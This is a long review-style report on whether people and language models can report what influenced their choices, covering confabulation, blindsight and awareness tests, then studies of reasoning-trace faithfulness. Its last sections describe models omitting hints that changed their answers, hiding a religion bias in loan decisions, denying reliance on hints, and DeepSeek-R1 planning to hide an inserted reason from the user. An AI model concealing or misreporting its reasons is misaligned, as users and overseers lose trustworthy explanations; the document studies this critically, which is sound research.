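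The agreement with observers is impressive, but the experiment is weaker evidence about any one person's self-knowledge. Each correlation covers only five facts, so the difference between −0.31 and 0.14 means little. The figures are also averages over many people, so if spilled coffee endeared the applicant to one reader and annoyed another, both could have reported this correctly and the averages would not show it. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that for their own studies they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they add that most of their guesses about what would influence people were wrong too.

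### Explaining a choice of the wrong face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to catch people giving false reasons. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained the choice. Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected.

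Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. Even those who had unlimited time to choose between two quite dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27 percent. The overall figure was at most 26 percent when it included people who said only afterwards that they had noticed something. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde, so that feature cannot have been the reason for the choice. Others fitted only the original face, such as praise for the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped-in photograph. In these cases the participant evidently retained some trace of the original choice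 but did not object to the swap.

The dark-hair explanations are a very clear case of confabulation in healthy people. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, on which the similarity between these explanations and ordinary ones makes the ordinary ones suspect too. That conclusion is hard to draw from the similarity alone. A photograph that someone has just handed you as your choice is strong evidence of what you chose, and outside a laboratory it would nearly always be correct. People may rely on such evidence when they have it and still remember their reasons reasonably well when nobody has misled them.

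The low detection rates also probably overstate how often people miss a swap, since some may notice one and say nothing. In *Aligning to Illusions*, which also tried a version of the procedure on language models, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers, then sometimes showed them the rejected answer as the one they had selected. Participants caught 9 percent of 200 swaps. One participant, who had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the other, which was factually wrong, as "specific and accurate." But nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed it and been too polite or unsure to speak up, or the questionnaire itself may have made them suspicious.

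### Were these fair tests of awareness?

Newell and Shanks (2014) argue in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that many claims of unconscious influence rest on poor tests of awareness. In their view, researchers should ask people about the information that actually drove the decision, either as they decide or immediately afterwards, with the same cues present. They also recommend protecting the answers from irrelevant pressures, such as the wish to look sensible.

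Newell and Shanks think the stockings experiment asked about the wrong thing. Shoppers looked at the pairs one at a time, usually from left to right. Suppose each shopper followed the rule "prefer the new pair if it is no worse than the last one." With identical pairs, a shopper who went from left to right would always choose the one on the far right. Her reason would be a comparison of quality, and position would matter only because it set the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that skeptics about introspection look for knowledge of what caused a decision process when they should look for knowledge of the process itself.

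This is a good defense of the shoppers' introspection, although the rule is a conjecture, since nobody asked them whether they had followed it. But it doesn't make their denials true. If moving a pair from right to left would have changed the choice, position made a difference, whatever steps came in between. "Quality" can be an honest account of what a shopper was thinking, but it will mislead someone who wants to know what would have changed the decision. The loan model's explanation, which cited debt and left out religion, raises the same issue.

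Newell and Shanks also point to later studies in which people explained their own responses better than observers could. They find little convincing evidence of unconscious influence in the areas of decision-making they review. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that research has not established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious," but warn against concluding that unconscious influences don't exist. Their caution seems right, because a bad test of awareness can't show whether people were aware.

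### Comparing reported weights with real choices

A fairer test studies one person at a time. Researchers collect many of the person's decisions, use statistics to estimate how much weight each factor carried, and compare these estimates with the weights the person reports. Early studies found poor agreement, and Newell and Shanks cite a correlation of only 0.34 for 13 professional stockbrokers. They suspect that the method underestimated what experts knew, because people who struggle to put numbers on their habits may still recognize them. In a study by Harries and colleagues, doctors made prescribing decisions for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 charts showing the weights that different doctors had used and picked the three most like his or her own. These three included the doctor's own chart 48 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected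 from guessing.

Nisbett and Wilson had already replied to results like these that experts may simply remember the rules they learned in training. That reply works less well against *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which tested members of the public. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or in another study between two films, with nine attributes of each option listed in a table. They then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to that person's choices was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. The 147 decision scientists asked to predict the result for homes guessed 0.44 on average.

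About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding them and the few similar people in the film study lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People described how they had combined the attributes less accurately. Between 35 and 47 percent identified the correct method out of six, compared with the 17 percent expected from guessing.

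Morris and colleagues also recruited observers. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. This was a harder standard than that of Nisbett and Bellows, whose observers saw only a summary of the facts. Participants still described their own weights more accurately than the observers did. For home choices, their average correlation was 0.80, against about 0.63 for observers. For film choices, it was 0.57, against about 0.32.

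So people knew something about their choices that a motivated observer could not work out from watching them. This knowledge need not have come from introspection, since someone may already know that she hates small homes and infer that size must have mattered to her. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they do not rule it out. They had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and made every attribute visible.

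The questions covered only the nine attributes in the table. A participant who tended to choose whichever home was on the right would have had no chance to report or deny it. High accuracy about the listed attributes is therefore compatible with the stockings result. The same shopper could correctly report how important price was while denying the effect of position.

### Remembering a thought or inferring a cause

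Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offer a theory of when each kind of result should occur. They hold that people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. A person who thinks aloud while solving a problem mostly puts these contents into words. But explaining why they acted as they did may require information they never attended to. They then have no memory of it to report, so they have to infer an answer.

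In one experiment they describe, a boy learned to predict from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he accurately said he didn't know. The experimenters pressed him, which led him to give a description that didn't match the real patterns.

People are much better at reporting their current thoughts. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated the rule they were following on each trial, and they put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would on only 11 of 34,408 trials. This shows that the stated rule matched the action, but not where the rule came from, and stating a rule may also commit people to following it. Even a good record of someone's thoughts leaves things out, especially steps that practice has made automatic. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl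 Duncker's remark that such a record is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits.

Their distinction explains much of the disagreement. Morris's participants could attend to price or size while they chose, and the shoppers had no reason to attend to position. But people can attend to an influence and still misreport its effect. The students who explained their answer of "Tide" could recall the word pairs, and those who watched the cold teacher had certainly noticed his coldness. Both groups knew the influence was present but were wrong about what it did. Asking people soon after they choose doesn't ensure an accurate report either, since Johansson's participants gave wrong reasons within moments of choosing a face.

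People seem to report an influence best when they used it deliberately as a reason and the question names it. They also do well when the common belief about an influence is right, as with the effect of academic credentials on judgments of intelligence, although their reports then add little to what an observer could guess. They do worst with influences that hardly anyone would count as a reason, such as the order of the options or the presence of bystanders, which makes people less likely to help someone in distress. Nisbett and Wilson recount that Bibb Latané and John Darley asked participants about the effect of bystanders in every way they could think of, and participants persistently denied being influenced.

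Even under good conditions, the accuracy of Morris's participants ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and their scores on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight did not predict who would be accurate.

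## How to tell a lack of awareness from a cautious answer

D.B. may have said he saw nothing in his blind area because he lacked access to what was shown there, or because he had a strict criterion for saying he saw something. Signal detection theory separates the two explanations by using a person's mistakes as well as their correct answers.

The theory assumes that the person has some internal evidence of a stimulus on every trial, even a blank one. The amount varies at random, but a stimulus raises it on average. The person says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold, called the response criterion. In the simplest version, the evidence forms one bell curve on blank trials and another of the same width on stimulus trials. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies from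 the midpoint between them.

Researchers calculate both from the hit rate, which is how often the person says "yes" to a stimulus, and the false alarm rate, which is how often they say "yes" to a blank:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64. If a person says "yes" equally often with and without a stimulus, d′ is zero. A positive c means the person leans towards "no."

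Calculating sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) requires a false alarm rate, which comes from blank trials. Research on inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task miss something as obvious as a person in a gorilla suit, long relied on asking them whether they had noticed anything unusual. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, added trials with no unexpected object. In one experiment, 71 percent of the people shown an unexpected object said they had noticed something, as did 7.2 percent of those shown none. That makes d′ about 2.0 and c 0.45, so people leaned towards denying that they had noticed anything. In another experiment, 28.6 percent of participants denied noticing anything unusual after an extra red line appeared. When the researchers told them about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6 percent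 of them chose correctly.

An object is unexpected only once, so each person completed a single trial, and Nartker and colleagues pooled the answers as if one observer had given them all. The pooled figure doesn't show whether most of the people who denied seeing the line had a faint impression of it, or a few saw it clearly but said they hadn't.

### Forced choice and yes-or-no questions

We would expect a cautious person with some conscious vision to succeed at forced choice even after answering "no." To find out whether caution fully explains the result, researchers have to compare sensitivity in the yes/no and forced-choice tasks.

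An invented patient says "yes" on 5 percent of trials with a flash and 1 percent of trials without one. His d′ is −1.64 − (−2.33), or about 0.68, and his criterion, c, is about 2, which is very strict. When the experimenter presents two intervals and asks which one contained the flash, he is right 80 percent of the time. He needs no threshold for this, because he can pick the interval with more evidence of a flash. His choice depends on the difference between two noisy amounts of evidence, which varies √2 times as much as one amount alone, so here d′ = √2 × z(80%), or about 1.19. If a strict criterion were the only reason he rarely said "yes", d′ would be the same in both tasks.

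Comparing percentages of correct answers would have exaggerated the difference between the two tasks. If half the yes-or-no trials are blank, this patient gets 52 percent of them right, against 80 percent in forced choice. But a patient with a d′ of 1.19 in both tasks and the same 1 percent of false alarms would say "yes" to only 13 percent of the flashes and get 56 percent of the yes-or-no trials right. Most of the drop from 80 to 52 therefore comes from caution, but caution doesn't explain why he says "yes" to 5 percent of the flashes instead of 13. His yes-or-no d′ depends heavily on a single response, because he gave only one false alarm in 100 blank trials, and a second would cut the estimate from 0.68 to 0.41.

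Azzopardi and Cowey (1997), in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*, made this comparison with G.Y., the blindsight patient. His sensitivity was significantly higher in forced choice than in the yes-or-no task, but healthy people showed no significant difference. They concluded that a difference in response bias could not be the whole explanation. In *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998), they tested him with static and moving targets. His c was about 2 in the yes-or-no task and about 0 in forced choice, so he was extremely cautious when answering yes or no. For moving targets, his sensitivity was the same in both tasks, so caution could account for the whole gap. For static targets, his sensitivity was still higher in forced choice. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, also found higher sensitivity in forced choice in two macaques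 with damage to V1 on one side, but not when they showed the animals barely visible targets in the normal half of the visual field.

Phillips offers two ways to reconcile the static result with his view that blindsight is poor but conscious vision. First, he notes that the √2 conversion does not hold for every stimulus. It did hold for the healthy people in Azzopardi and Cowey's study, however, so it would have to fail for G.Y. in particular. Second, he suggests that G.Y.'s criterion drifted from trial to trial, a possibility Azzopardi and Cowey had raised in later work. A drifting criterion acts like extra noise, which lowers d′ in the yes-or-no task but not in forced choice. The order of G.Y.'s answers showed some signs of such drift.

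For drift to bring the invented patient's 1.19 down to 0.68, his threshold would have to vary about 1.4 times as much as the evidence itself. That seems like a lot, though perhaps not for a man judging impressions unlike anything in his normal vision. The static result still rules out a fixed, strict criterion as the full explanation. It shows that he used the extra information less in his "yes" and "no" answers than in his choices, but not that the information was unconscious.

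### Betting on an answer

People who hold back because a "yes" might embarrass them may be franker when money is at stake. *Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) explains a method that Persaud, McLeod and Cowey proposed in 2007 as a measure of awareness. A person makes a decision and bets on it, winning the stake if the decision was right and losing it if not. Nobody has to interpret a word like "aware." G.Y. could bet 1 or 2 units. According to Phillips, he was right 70 percent of the time but placed the best bet on only 48 percent of his decisions. At that accuracy, each unit he staked would earn him 0.4 units on average, so he should always have bet 2.

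But bets have a criterion too. Most people dislike losing a sum more than they like winning it, so they may bet low even when they think they are probably right. In *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* (Fleming and Dolan, 2010), 13 people judged whether a briefly flashed string of letters was a word, then bet either 50 pence or a larger sum, which varied from £1 to £10. As the larger sum grew, people chose it less often after correct answers, although they were just as good at recognizing words. In the model that best fitted their bets, losses weighed on average 2.74 times as much as gains. On a simplified calculation, someone with that weighting should raise a bet only when at least 73 percent sure. G.Y. could therefore have bet low even if he knew exactly how accurate he was.

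Fleming and Dolan also applied the signal detection formulas to the bets, counting a high bet on a right answer as a hit and one on a wrong answer as a false alarm. Raising the stake mainly made the criterion stricter. But for the strings that were hardest to see, the bets' sensitivity (d′) also fell, from 0.91 with £1 at stake to 0.50 with £10, so calculating d′ does not fully remove the effect of money.

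Persaud answers this kind of objection by comparing one person's bets under different conditions. In a later study that Phillips discusses, G.Y.'s bets tracked his accuracy less well in the blind half of his visual field than in the sighted half, even when he was equally accurate in both. That is better evidence than the 48 percent, since a general dislike of losing should affect both halves. Phillips objects that the measure still mixed sensitivity with bias, and that G.Y. may have been more afraid of losing where he felt less certain. Good betting would not have proved awareness in either study, because the most profitable strategy didn't require knowing which answers were right. It was to bet high every time in the first study and to bet on his own answer every time in the later one.

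Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, compared bets with statements of confidence. Students memorized strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed them. One group bet one or two sweets on each judgment, and the other said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. Bets distinguished right from wrong judgments no better than words did. The first group made the lower bet on 63 percent of trials, while the second said they were guessing on only 46 percent. In the betting group, more risk-averse people seemed less aware of their knowledge. Dienes and Seth then tried a version without losses, in which people chose to bet on either their own judgment or a random process. Risk aversion no longer affected how aware people seemed. When people preferred the random process, their judgments were still better than chance, which is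 fairly good evidence of knowledge they did not know they had.

### Trying not to use the information

The psychologist Larry Jacoby based a test on the idea that a person who is aware of a piece of information can decide not to use it. In one version, which uses a word-completion task like the one in the studies of amnesia, people study a list that includes "table" and later see the cue TAB. Under inclusion instructions, they complete the letters with a word from the list if they can. Under exclusion instructions, they must use a word that was not on the list. Someone who remembers studying "table" will then avoid it, but someone who is influenced by the list without remembering the word may still answer "table" more often than people who never studied it.

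Jacoby's 1991 procedure turns the two results into estimates. Let R be the chance of recollecting the word and A the chance that it comes to mind automatically:

inclusion rate = R + A(1 − R)

exclusion rate = A(1 − R)

Subtracting the exclusion rate from the inclusion rate gives R. If people produce listed words 60 percent of the time under inclusion and 20 percent under exclusion, R is 40 percent and A is 20/60, or about 33 percent. These estimates are valid only if recollection and automatic influence are independent and the automatic part stays the same whatever the instructions. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reports that the estimate of familiarity, which is supposed to be automatic, changed with the mix of items on the test and with whether people could give the test their full attention. The raw exclusion result is therefore safer to rely on than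 the estimates of R and A derived from it.

Persaud and Cowey gave G.Y. an exclusion task in *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision* (2008). A striped patch appeared in the upper or lower part of one side of his visual field, and he had to name the part where it did not appear. He managed this on his sighted side. On his blind side he tended to name the patch's real location, and did so more often as its contrast increased. At high contrast the instruction made almost no difference, as he chose the real location 62 percent of the time when told to avoid it and 64 percent when told to report it.

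Persaud and Cowey argued that this result could not be an artifact of response bias, since G.Y. never had to say what he saw. Phillips replies that G.Y. may have followed the rule "pick the place that seems stronger, unless I actually see the patch, and then pick the other." If his standard for "actually see" was very strict, he would hardly ever have switched. This is possible but odd, because he could have followed the instruction without any such standard by choosing whichever place seemed weaker. Phillips's better point is that the usual explanation is incomplete too. If unconscious information can guide a slow, voluntary choice of one location, it is unclear why it can't guide a choice of the other.

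### Three traps

All these tests can miss awareness if the question is about something other than what drove the behavior. Phillips describes an experiment by Stoerig and Barth, who flashed a bright spot at many places in G.Y.'s blind area and told him to press a button when he saw something. He almost never pressed it, but when they told him to press it if he was aware of something, he responded in large parts of the same area. Similarly, if a second shape quickly follows a target, healthy people may detect the target only because the second shape seems to expand or change in brightness. They can then honestly deny having seen the target.

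The form of the question matters too. In the Iowa gambling task, people learn by trial and error which of four card decks pay best. Researchers who asked open-ended questions concluded that people made good choices before they knew why, but others who asked for specific, quantitative judgments found that people did know. Persaud suggests that questions can even change the awareness they are supposed to measure.

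Awareness tests are also often too weak to detect awareness that exists. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes an analysis of 67 experiments in which people learned to find a target faster in displays that repeated. None of the awareness tests produced a significant result, and researchers had concluded that the learning was unconscious. But the tests had an average power of only about 0.2, which means they would miss real awareness of the expected size about four times in five. Pooling the experiments revealed a small but significant awareness effect of 0.16 standard deviations. Failing to find a correlation between awareness and performance can be just as misleading. One experiment reported a correlation of only 0.14, but the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.42 to 0.62.

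Shanks mainly criticizes the practice of testing everyone's awareness, keeping only the people who seem unaware, and analyzing their behavior separately. Someone who would get 60 percent of answers right in the long run has about a one-in-four chance of scoring 10 or less out of 20, so a group selected for scores at or below chance will include people who were aware but unlucky. Because of regression to the mean, their bad luck on the awareness test doesn't carry over to the other measure, where they still show the effects of what they noticed. Shanks simulated 200 people whose awareness and performance scores correlated at 0.28. Those with no measured awareness still had an average performance effect of 64, compared with 101 for the whole group.

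Researchers dispute how much of the published evidence this undermines. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the mean does not explain away nonconscious process*, used their own simulations to argue that Shanks had overestimated the problem, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* replies to them. Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, accept his criticism but propose a correction. They estimate how large an effect the wrongly classified people could produce alone, then check whether the observed effect is larger. They also found that the awareness tests in only 4 of 18 experiments met a conventional standard of reliability. But even a good test will look unreliable if everyone in a study really is unaware, because their scores then differ only by luck.

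Selection causes the same problem in research on language models. Someone who studies only the reasoning traces in which a checker found no mention of an influence will include some where the checker missed a mention.

### The same tests for a model

In some ways, a language model is easier to test than a patient. Researchers can restart it repeatedly from an identical state, and if they have access to its scores for the next token, they can read the probability of each answer. Suppose the chance of a "yes" is 5 percent when an influence is present and 1 percent when it is absent. If researchers sample one answer in each condition, both will probably be "no", but they can see the difference in the probabilities.

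A forced-choice question needs a control. If an auditor asks the loan model which of four facts changed its decision, the model may choose religion only because its training data contained a lot about discrimination. The auditor has to offer the same list in cases where religion had no effect and check whether the model chooses religion less often.

| Test for people | Version for a model | What it helps to rule out |
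|---|---|---|
| Choosing which interval held the stimulus | Choosing the influence from a list of candidates, in varying order | A strict criterion for admitting any influence |
| Bets or confidence ratings | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of one sampled answer | A real difference hidden by a constant "no" |
| Blank trials | The same question with no influence present | A "yes" or a choice that the model would give anyway |
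| Exclusion instructions | An instruction not to use the influence, then a check on whether the output still shifts | Mistaking a stated intention to ignore the influence for control over it |

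## Changing the input and checking the explanation

Researchers can run an experiment like the stockings one on a language model without access to its activations, just as the original needed no access to the shoppers' brains. Engineers call this black-box testing because it uses only inputs and outputs.

Most of these studies add a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example a line saying that a user who is usually right believes the answer is B. The researchers ask the question with and without the hint and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. They then check whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint.

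*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Miles Turpin and colleagues with introducing this design in 2023. They attributed an answer to an authority, or arranged worked examples so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. These changes affected the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar study on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trace before answering. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, did so 39 percent of the time. For a more worrying class of hints, including a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, because the traces that left out the hint were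 longer on average than those that mentioned it.

### What a mention rate measures

Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open reasoning models and found much higher rates, from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Some of that spread comes from real differences between models, and some comes from how researchers count. When Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 answers, their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about a user's opinion, some classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. A trace can include a passing mention of a hint, an argument against it, or a statement that the answer depends on it, and researchers have to decide which of these to count.

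How often researchers find an acknowledgment also depends on where they look. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the thinking text but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the influence and suppress it in their output. But the models may just be writing the kind of answer people usually want, which leaves out most of the working. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will miss most of the acknowledgments.

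The kinds of hints that models acknowledge most often differ between studies. In one comparison in *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models acknowledged a leaked answer 1 to 3 percent of the time and a user's opinion 17 to 47 percent of the time. In Young's study, however, the user's opinion was among the hints models acknowledged least. How often a model acknowledges one set of hints is therefore a poor guide to how often it would mention some other influence.

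In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's computation is spread over many parts of the network that work in parallel, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. Many of the traces that failed a hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, more than half of them in some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they could generate more text, so one trace that omits the hint is weak evidence that the model can't report it. But this argument doesn't help a reader who needed to know about the omitted factor, such as a bank whose loan decisions shift with applicants' religion.

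Hint tests still work on current models, but less well than they used to. Claude models up to Fable 5 still switch to hinted answers, as do recent GPT and Gemini models. Anthropic overstated the decline when it wrote, in the documents accompanying several of its 2025 models, that they hardly followed the hints any more, which left little to measure. The Claude, GPT and Gemini models all follow wrong hints less often than correct ones, but correct hints make a poor test, because a model that got a question wrong may get it right on a second try without any help. Researchers therefore need wrong hints and hard questions. Some companies also show only a summary of the trace, which may leave out a hint that appears in the full trace.

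### Finding influences that nobody planted

An auditor examining a loan model doesn't know in advance which facts to vary. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for those facts. They had seven models decide whom to interview for a job, which loans to approve and which students to admit. For each of these three tasks, a separate language model that had no access to the tested models' decisions read 30 sample applications and proposed concepts that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's gender or how formally they wrote.

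The separate model also wrote instructions for adding each concept to an application and for removing it, which produced pairs of applications that should differ only in that concept. Another model checked the edits and removed 42 percent of the proposed concepts because the edits risked changing something else. The researchers then dropped every concept that the tested model cited as a reason in more than 30 percent of its ordinary responses.

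For the remaining concepts, they compared the tested model's decisions on the two versions of each application. They used McNemar's test, which ignores every pair where the decision stayed the same. Let f be the number of flips in favor of applicants with the concept, and a the number against them. If the concept makes no difference, a flip is equally likely to go either way, so f and a should be about equal. The test measures how far apart they are:

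z = (f − a) / √(f + a)

A z beyond about 2 in either direction would be significant for a single concept. Because Arcuschin and colleagues tested many concepts, they divided the usual 5 percent limit on false positives by the number of concepts, which requires a z further from zero. They then checked the traces from the flipped pairs. If more than 30 percent of the traces cited the concept as a reason, they did not count it as an unmentioned bias. They allowed some mentions because the model that detects them makes mistakes; it agreed with human annotators on 84 percent of a sample.

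Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4 percent of the flips, well below the threshold. Minority-religion applicants had a 3.7-point advantage over 2,500 applications, which means that flips in their favor outnumbered flips against them by about 92. The reported p-value, about 9 in 10 million, corresponds to a z-score of about 4.9. Together these figures imply roughly 350 flips, about 220 in favor and 130 against.

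The 130 flips affect how to interpret the 12.4 percent. If they were random, about 130 of the 220 were probably random too, and religion caused only the remaining 90 or so. A trace for a random flip omits nothing by leaving out religion. The 12.4 percent amounts to about 44 mentions. On the most favorable assumption, that all 44 fell among the 90 flips religion caused, Claude cited religion in nearly half of those cases and omitted a real influence in the rest. The possible randomness also means that nobody can say whether religion decided any particular application, including the one that opened this report's discussion of loans.

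These are omissions. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, came closer to denial. It mentioned demographic facts far more often than the other models did, and in loan decisions it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting." If such a fact did change Grok's decisions, this description would be a false denial, which is arguably worse than silence. But dismissals count as mentions, so Grok ranks as the most transparent of the seven models.

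To test how many hidden biases the method catches, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor certain applicants and either to state the bias in its reasoning or to keep it secret. The method found 85 percent of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the stated ones. It is less reliable at identifying exactly what caused an effect, since a changed first name can suggest age or social class as well as gender. Still, every gender effect it found in the main tests favored women and every racial or ethnic effect favored minorities, which would be unlikely if the effects were only noise.

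### Noticing a hint and relying on it

A model that doesn't mention an influence might still admit it if asked. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, put hints pointing to wrong answers into questions for 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of 1,908 trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them, the models said in 99.4 percent of trials that they had noticed. Mehta concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them.

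The 20.7 percent covers all trials, including the many in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so leaving it out hid nothing. The 99.4 percent is also less impressive than it looks, because the original question was still in the conversation. A model asked about hints can go back and find one, whether or not it registered the hint while answering. Mehta does not report asking the follow-up question after trials without a hint, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with the 99.4 percent.

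The follow-up also combined two questions, whether the model noticed the hint and whether it relied on it. A model can truthfully say that it noticed a hint but falsely deny relying on it, as Nisbett and Wilson's students remembered the word pairs but denied that they had led to "Tide." Mehta's figures suggest that this happened often. In 382 trials, a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Mehta classifies 65 of these as admitting the hint afterwards and 317 as denying it. But given the reported rates of noticing, models denied noticing the hint in at most about 33 trials, so in most of the 317 they must have said that they noticed it. Unless the classification is wrong, they were probably denying the hint's influence, and in that case models denied relying on the hint in 83 percent of the 382 trials.

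This difference in the question would explain why one study finds that models readily acknowledge hints while another finds that they deny using them. Mehta doesn't explain the mismatch, though, so this is a guess about the coding. A proper test would ask separately whether the model noticed the hint and whether it relied on it.

It would also have to establish that the hint changed the answer. Mehta counts a model as following a hint whenever it picks the hinted option, without checking what it would have answered otherwise. Across the main experiment, models chose the hinted answer 1,281 times and the two other wrong answers a combined 1,075 times, or about 540 each. If models would have chosen the hinted option about that often without the hint, then about 40 percent of the apparent cases of following a hint were not caused by it, and a model that denied being influenced in those cases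 was right.

Mehta also instructed models to check each question for hints and report any before answering. They mentioned the hint every time in the main experiment, and 85 to 90 percent of the time in a later one with more kinds of hint. But they also reported a hint in 68.2 percent of 220 trials where the question contained none. When asked to name the largest mammal, Claude Opus 4 suggested that "Blue Whale" was so obviously the expected answer that it could count as a hint. With a hit rate of 88 percent and a false alarm rate of 68 percent, d′, which measures how well the models distinguished questions with hints from those without, is only about 0.7. The instruction therefore mostly made the models more likely to report a hint whether or not there was one.

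Some of those false reports may be detection errors. Mehta detected mentions with a list of words that included "hint" and "notice," so a model that wrote "I notice no hints" would apparently count as reporting one. The blue whale example shows that some of the false reports were genuine. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6 to 27.7 percent with the instruction, and the share of answers that followed the hint rose from 29.5 to 53.2 percent. Mehta did not match the questions across conditions, so harder questions may explain part of these differences.

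### Reasons inserted into the trace

A hint in the question comes from the user, so a model may have no particular reason to treat it as part of its own thinking. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the influence in the reasoning trace instead. They asked three open models for 50 different lists, each with one item that the models almost always included. In the list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, that item was Albert Einstein.

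The researchers then wrote a first-person reason for leaving out that item into the trace and let the model continue. Some reasons were extreme, such as avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans. Others were plausible, such as avoiding him because pseudoscientific groups had used his name. Across 45,000 samples, 15,000 had no inserted reason, and in those the models included the expected item more than 99 percent of the time. They included it much less often when a reason was inserted. The researchers then asked why the item was missing, and counted an answer as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

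| Model | Omitted the item, extreme reason | Omitted the item, plausible reason | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% | 56.4% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9% | 92.9% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% | 86.1% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

When the models did not disclose the reason, they typically made up another one, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

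The disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. The paper states in one place that the follow-up question went only to models that had left out the item, and in another that it went to all 30,000 samples with an inserted reason. If it went to all of them, DeepSeek-R1 was often asked about lists that still contained Einstein, where there was no omission to explain. Counting only the lists without the item could raise its disclosure rate for plausible reasons from 35 to as much as 63 percent. The rate for extreme reasons would still be only about 7 percent.

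The interpretation of these failures depends on whether the model still had access to its earlier trace. Chat software often deletes old traces before the next turn. If that happened here, the model was like an amnesic patient, with access to an event's effect in the list but no record of the event. It would have had to reconstruct a reason, and it would have been unlikely to produce "I hate humans".

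Hao and colleagues do not say what the models could see in every case, but the trace probably remained visible in most. In one printed conversation, DeepSeek-R1 recalls its earlier resentment of humanity, decides that it can't reveal it, plans an academic-sounding excuse and adds that "the user must never know." The disclosure rates also suggest that the trace remained. Qwen3-235B gave the plausible reason 70.9 percent of the time. It could hardly have guessed so often that it had left out Einstein because of pseudoscientific groups, so it must have been able to read the trace, unless its lists had already stated these reasons. If the researchers handled both kinds of reason alike, it could also read the extreme ones, yet it disclosed those only 17.9 percent of the time.

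This looks much more like withholding than a lack of access, and the printed plan to deceive the user comes close to lying. But the setup encouraged the deception. In the printed conversations, the researchers told the model that its thinking was private and that the user couldn't see it without permission. They also supplied the hatred, and a model that continues a hateful character's private thoughts may also write that character's lies. The experiment shows that a model can read a reason in its own trace, act on it and give the user a different one. It is much weaker evidence of how often models do this with reasons they come up with themselves.

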